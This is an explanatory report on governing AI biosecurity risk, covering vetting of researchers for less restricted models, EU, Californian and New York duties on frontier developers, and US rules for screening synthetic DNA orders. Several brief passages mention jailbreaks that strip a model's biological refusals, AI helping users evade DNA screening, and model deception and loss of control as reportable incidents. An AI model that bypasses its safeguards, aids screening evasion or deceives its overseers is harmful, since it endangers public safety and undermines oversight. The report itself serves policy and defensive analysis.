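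Researchers excluded from restricted access can still use public models for most biology, and they can turn to open-weight models when the public ones refuse. That keeps their research going, but it moves some of the most sensitive questions to systems that no developer monitors. This is a practical reason, besides fairness, to approve small and foreign laboratories where possible.

A company also decides who counts as a legitimate scientist. OpenAI's help page refers rejected applicants to their decision notice and describes no independent appeal. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects to companies making such decisions at all. Vesti.bg reports that he compares this to letting companies choose how much pollution may go into a child's drinking water.

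Universities and public-health agencies could do some of the vetting, since they know their scientists better than an AI company does. But they would have an interest in approving their own staff, so the developer would still need to monitor use. Publishing approval rates by country and type of organisation would at least let outsiders see whether the vetting mainly keeps out dangerous applicants or favours large, wealthy institutions.

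## Legal duties on AI developers and on sellers of synthetic DNA

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which biologists may use their less restricted models. In most cases so far, the developers also chose the tests and judged the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the main consequence of breaking its own safety policy would have been damage to its reputation. Since then, the European Union and California have put legal duties on the largest developers, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. These laws differ in whether the developer must test for biological misuse, whether an outsider must test too, whether the developer must stop or change a release after a bad result, and who can enforce the rules.

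Sellers of synthetic DNA face separate rules, which the US government tightened in November 2026. These rules matter even if every safeguard on a model fails, because someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence still has to get the DNA.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It doesn't mention biology, but one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation and impose no duties, lists biological risks and "the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered".

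The July 2025 code of practice is more specific than the Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show it another way. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

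Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or they search for suitable evaluators and find none. The first exception avoids pointless repetition, but in a series of small improvements, each model could look similar to the last. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Through this kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found that the model's own refusals had almost disappeared.

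The code comes closest to requiring that a bad result stop a release. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or not releasing the model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, so a company that loosened a biological threshold would at least have to show the change to a regulator.

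The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

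The Commission's power to withdraw a model resembles the US government's use of export controls on Claude Fable 5, but the European procedure is more predictable. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue in which the developer offers binding commitments. This could take too long if a dangerous jailbreak were already public, but the company would know which law it was accused of breaking.

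The Act exempts open-weight models from some requirements, but not if they have systemic risk. A developer planning to publish the weights of a model with systemic risk therefore has the same duty to test as OpenAI or Anthropic. The enforcement powers are much weaker once the weights are public, because a recall order would not reach existing copies. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so the Commission could easily act too late to prevent copying.

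### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that assistance could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

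SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it responds when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The law doesn't specify which biological tests to run or which scores should cause concern. A developer has to change a release after a bad result only if its own framework requires it.

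Even so, the words "comply with" matter considerably. A developer's promise to add safeguards at a certain threshold used to be voluntary, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. Because the law penalises companies for breaking commitments but not for withdrawing them in time, cautious lawyers have some reason to recommend promising less.

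SB 53 also addresses marginal risk by excluding dangers from information that the public can already find in substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a search engine as evidence that information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. This avoids much of the problem with comparing each new model only to the last one.

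California does not require outside testing. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and, when it releases a model, disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it could lawfully report that none were.

The law's duty to report incidents is also poorly suited to biological misuse. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers harm that has resulted from a catastrophic risk, along with certain losses of control, thefts of model weights and deceptive behaviour by a model. A universal jailbreak for biology that nobody has yet used to cause harm appears to fall outside this definition, although a report would be most useful at that stage.

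The maximum penalties are small relative to the revenue of the largest companies. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California.

New York's RAISE Act will be similar to California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version dropped that ban and, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. It is stricter than SB 53 about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

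The dropped ban would have addressed the danger itself, while the final version mostly requires companies to follow their own plans. But the ban would have been hard to apply in biology, because a court would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable on evidence as uncertain as the Active Site trial's. Developers might then have avoided running trials that could be used against them. Without the ban, though, a company with a weak plan can follow it faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

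Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Audits are well suited to finding failures like the missing biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which an auditor could have noticed by comparing the company's description of its safeguards with its actual traffic. But annual audits are infrequent compared with model releases.

None of the three laws in force or about to take effect sets a technical minimum for safeguards, such as the list of common jailbreaks in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

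### Washington's order and the September accord

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, but when officials wanted Fable 5 taken offline ten days later, they used export controls instead. That suggests the order gave them no clear power to stop a release.

Government testers at CAISI have mostly depended on developers' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. These agreements give the government useful access, but neither side can be sure what a test result will lead to. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release, but this did not protect Anthropic from the export controls.

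On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on controlling their own AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force. It could still make outside audits normal, and companies would then find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are unworkable.

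### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute probably has more experience of breaking AI models' biological safeguards than any other public body, but no British law requires developers to submit their models. If OpenAI had refused to fix the vulnerabilities that the institute found in ChatGPT agent, the institute could not have stopped the launch.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, lists the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk of AI. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China also has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, which include security assessments and registration, but these focus largely on the content that services show users. Stricter rules on publishing model weights would matter more for biosecurity, since Chinese companies make the leading open models.

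| Regime | Must the developer test for biological misuse? | Must an outsider test? | Must a bad result change the release? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as part of assessing systemic risk | Not routinely, but the Commission can | The Commission can require it | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Usually, with two exceptions | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | The Commission, through the Act |
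| California's SB 53 | Yes, by methods it chooses | No | Only if its own framework requires it | The attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Broadly as in California | No | Broadly as in California | The attorney general |
| White House accord | No legal duty | The companies have promised an external auditor | No legal duty | Nobody |
| UK testing | No legal duty | No, the institute tests by agreement | No legal duty | Nobody |

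### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, or which one. As Chan and colleagues explain, synthesis is the step at which a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, however somebody designed it. Screening at this step works against people using closed models, altered open-weight models or published papers. It also covers the step of obtaining materials, which the Active Site trial could not measure because the organisers supplied them to participants.

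To screen an order, a supplier of synthetic DNA first compares it with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes this process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common precautions, but Gammack calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, so a company that skips it may win business from companies that screen.

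Screening DNA orders is not completely independent of AI safeguards, because a model can help someone evade the checks. SecureBio has a benchmark for this kind of evasion. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can also design sequences that bear less resemblance to known threats, which makes checks based on resemblance less reliable. Both problems are reasons to test screening tools as adversarially as AI models.

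### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as the replacement for a 2024 framework. President Trump ordered the replacement in 2025, and it arrived 15 months late. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

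It applies to anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences, including organisations that receive the money through another grantee. They must use only certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in a laboratory. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

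The earlier rules gave suppliers more discretion. Suppliers could choose their own screening software, although they were supposed to apply government standards where these existed (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of at least 50 nucleotides |
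| Screening tool | The supplier's choice | One verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Checks on suppliers | Mostly their own statements | Red-teaming by NIST |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

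A violation of the policy can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

The rules for DNA suppliers are clearer than those for AI developers on the same four questions. A government body writes the standard, tests the screening tools and tries to defeat them. Suppliers can't screen orders from federally funded laboratories with a tool that NIST hasn't verified. No American law gives a government tester the same role in deciding whether a frontier AI model is ready for customers.

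### The gaps experts see

The largest gap is that the policy covers only purchases made with federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. The White House wants the policy implemented in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that the text includes no means of achieving this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to accept the expense.

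Other specialists gave the policy qualified praise in comments to the journal Science (relayed in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, but thought that some important wording was still vague and that the policy would give institutions' biosafety staff much more work.

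Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly made synthesizers, although many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines. She also stressed that a dangerous pathogen can come from sources other than synthetic DNA.

NIST may not have enough money to carry out its duties under the policy. Endy said NIST had a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding, and the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". If verification falls behind, the government will have to delay the requirements or accept tools that nobody has tested properly. A future administration could also rewrite the policy, since it is not a statute.

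Foreign suppliers are harder for the US government to regulate. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, measured by number of companies rather than DNA sold. It proposes adding screening to the agenda of US–China talks on AI, because the subject is narrow, compliance is fairly easy to verify, and screening would place little burden on AI developers.

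Screening might spread to some foreign suppliers without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requiring screening for access to US customers could give foreign suppliers an economic reason to adopt it. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing parallel efforts. Hopkins would also use government purchasing and international standards to extend the rules, but warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them.

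### Who asked for mandatory screening

AI company leaders had asked for a broader requirement months earlier. Their appeal to Congress appeared on the evening of 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it. The appeal had 69 signatories that week, according to the newsletter of a national commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), and more have signed since.

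*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a signed statement published by FAI, one of its organisers, asks for every supplier and manufacturer of synthesis machines to screen orders, check customers and keep records. The records would let investigators trace a threat that got past the checks. The signatories expect this traceability to deter some misuse by itself.

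The letter describes the evidence on current AI-related threats as "genuinely mixed" and bases its case for screening on concerns that predate chatbots by decades. This helps explain why people who disagree about AI signed it. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies.

Screening would cost the AI companies very little, because the work falls on DNA suppliers. Altman and Amodei can more easily support a binding rule for another industry than one that could stop their own next model. But the DNA companies want the rule too. Gammack and Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience both signed. Companies that already screen would no longer lose orders to competitors that don't, which gives them a commercial interest in better screening.

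In January, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced a bill to require it, S. 3741. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is also backing the bill. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The letter asked Congress to act in its current session, but by mid-November NTI was aiming for early in the next one. NTI wants legislators to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to have the Commerce Department issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

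California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack welcomes the attempt but prefers a national law, since suppliers ship across state lines and differing state rules would be hard to administer. The signatories of the June letter also want a consistent national standard, but they encourage states to consider requirements based on existing guidelines.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has proposed targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic red-teaming. Legitimate customers would have cheap and easy access, and attackers would be unable to tell which suppliers are lax.

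If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, and an attacker chooses a supplier at random, the first dangerous order has about a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). That would be a poor rate for a chatbot's refusals, because a user can try again. A failed DNA order is riskier for the attacker, because the supplier can give the police a name, payment details and a delivery address. Customer checks and reporting therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the screening software.

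### RAND's four lines of defence

Screening belongs to a wider strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. It concentrates on extreme cases, with at least ten times the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic, and combines nine measures because its researchers expect attackers to find ways past any one of them. Steph Guerra, the lead author, described four lines of defence in an interview with RAND:

- Managing access to information, through safeguards on AI models and trusted access for researchers.
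- Keeping dangerous materials from attackers, for example by screening DNA orders.
- Detecting misuse early through real-time monitoring.
- Responding quickly to an attack and identifying who was responsible, which may also deter people from trying.

The laws on AI developers deal almost entirely with the first line of defence. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. A state can train its own specialists and make its own DNA, so screening commercial orders would probably not stop it either. A state has more reason than most lone attackers to fear retaliation, and Guerra expects early detection and attribution to be more useful against it.

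Novices present nearly the opposite problem. A novice who doesn't expect to survive an attack may not care about being identified later, but is much more likely than a capable attacker to need a chatbot's advice and a commercial supplier's DNA. A government that spent all its money on attribution would therefore leave the most accessible route to an attack open, and regulating only AI models would give it little protection against the most capable attackers.

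Pandemic preparation also limits the damage if other defences fail. 王 reports that Gronvall, who supports DNA screening, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness because they would help against a pandemic of any origin. Model safeguards lack this advantage because their value depends on how much AI helps attackers.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. Its researchers will use frontier AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation.

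AI companies are also providing a large share of the lab's resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are each offering £100 million in credits for their models. Google DeepMind will give the lab access to its Gemini models and contribute its own biosecurity experts. Basecamp Research, a British company, will supply specialised biological models.

If the companies provide all the credits, their contribution will make up two-thirds of the lab's £300 million in announced support. Measured by the companies' costs, the share is smaller, because running a model usually costs a company less than it charges customers. But the lab can spend the credits only on the donors' products, and a project built around one company's model could be hard to move if the company changed its terms or ended the arrangement.

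This dependence could also affect what the lab publishes. Its researchers may be among the first to notice that a model gives dangerous biological help or that its safeguards block urgent work on an outbreak. Criticising the supplier could then put their access at risk, even if the company never threatened to withdraw it. The ties between the government and the companies are already close. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*).

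There are still good reasons to accept the companies' help. A laboratory defending against AI-assisted attacks needs the best models, and having several suppliers gives it some choice. Its announced purpose is to develop defences, so it won't decide whether its donors may release their models. The government has announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which does test those models, and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

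The lab's independence will depend largely on the terms of the agreements. The government could publish the conditions under which a company may withdraw its credits, and guarantee researchers the right to publish findings about a donor's model without the donor's approval. It could also set aside some of the £100 million to pay for access directly, so the lab could finish an investigation if a company stopped cooperating.
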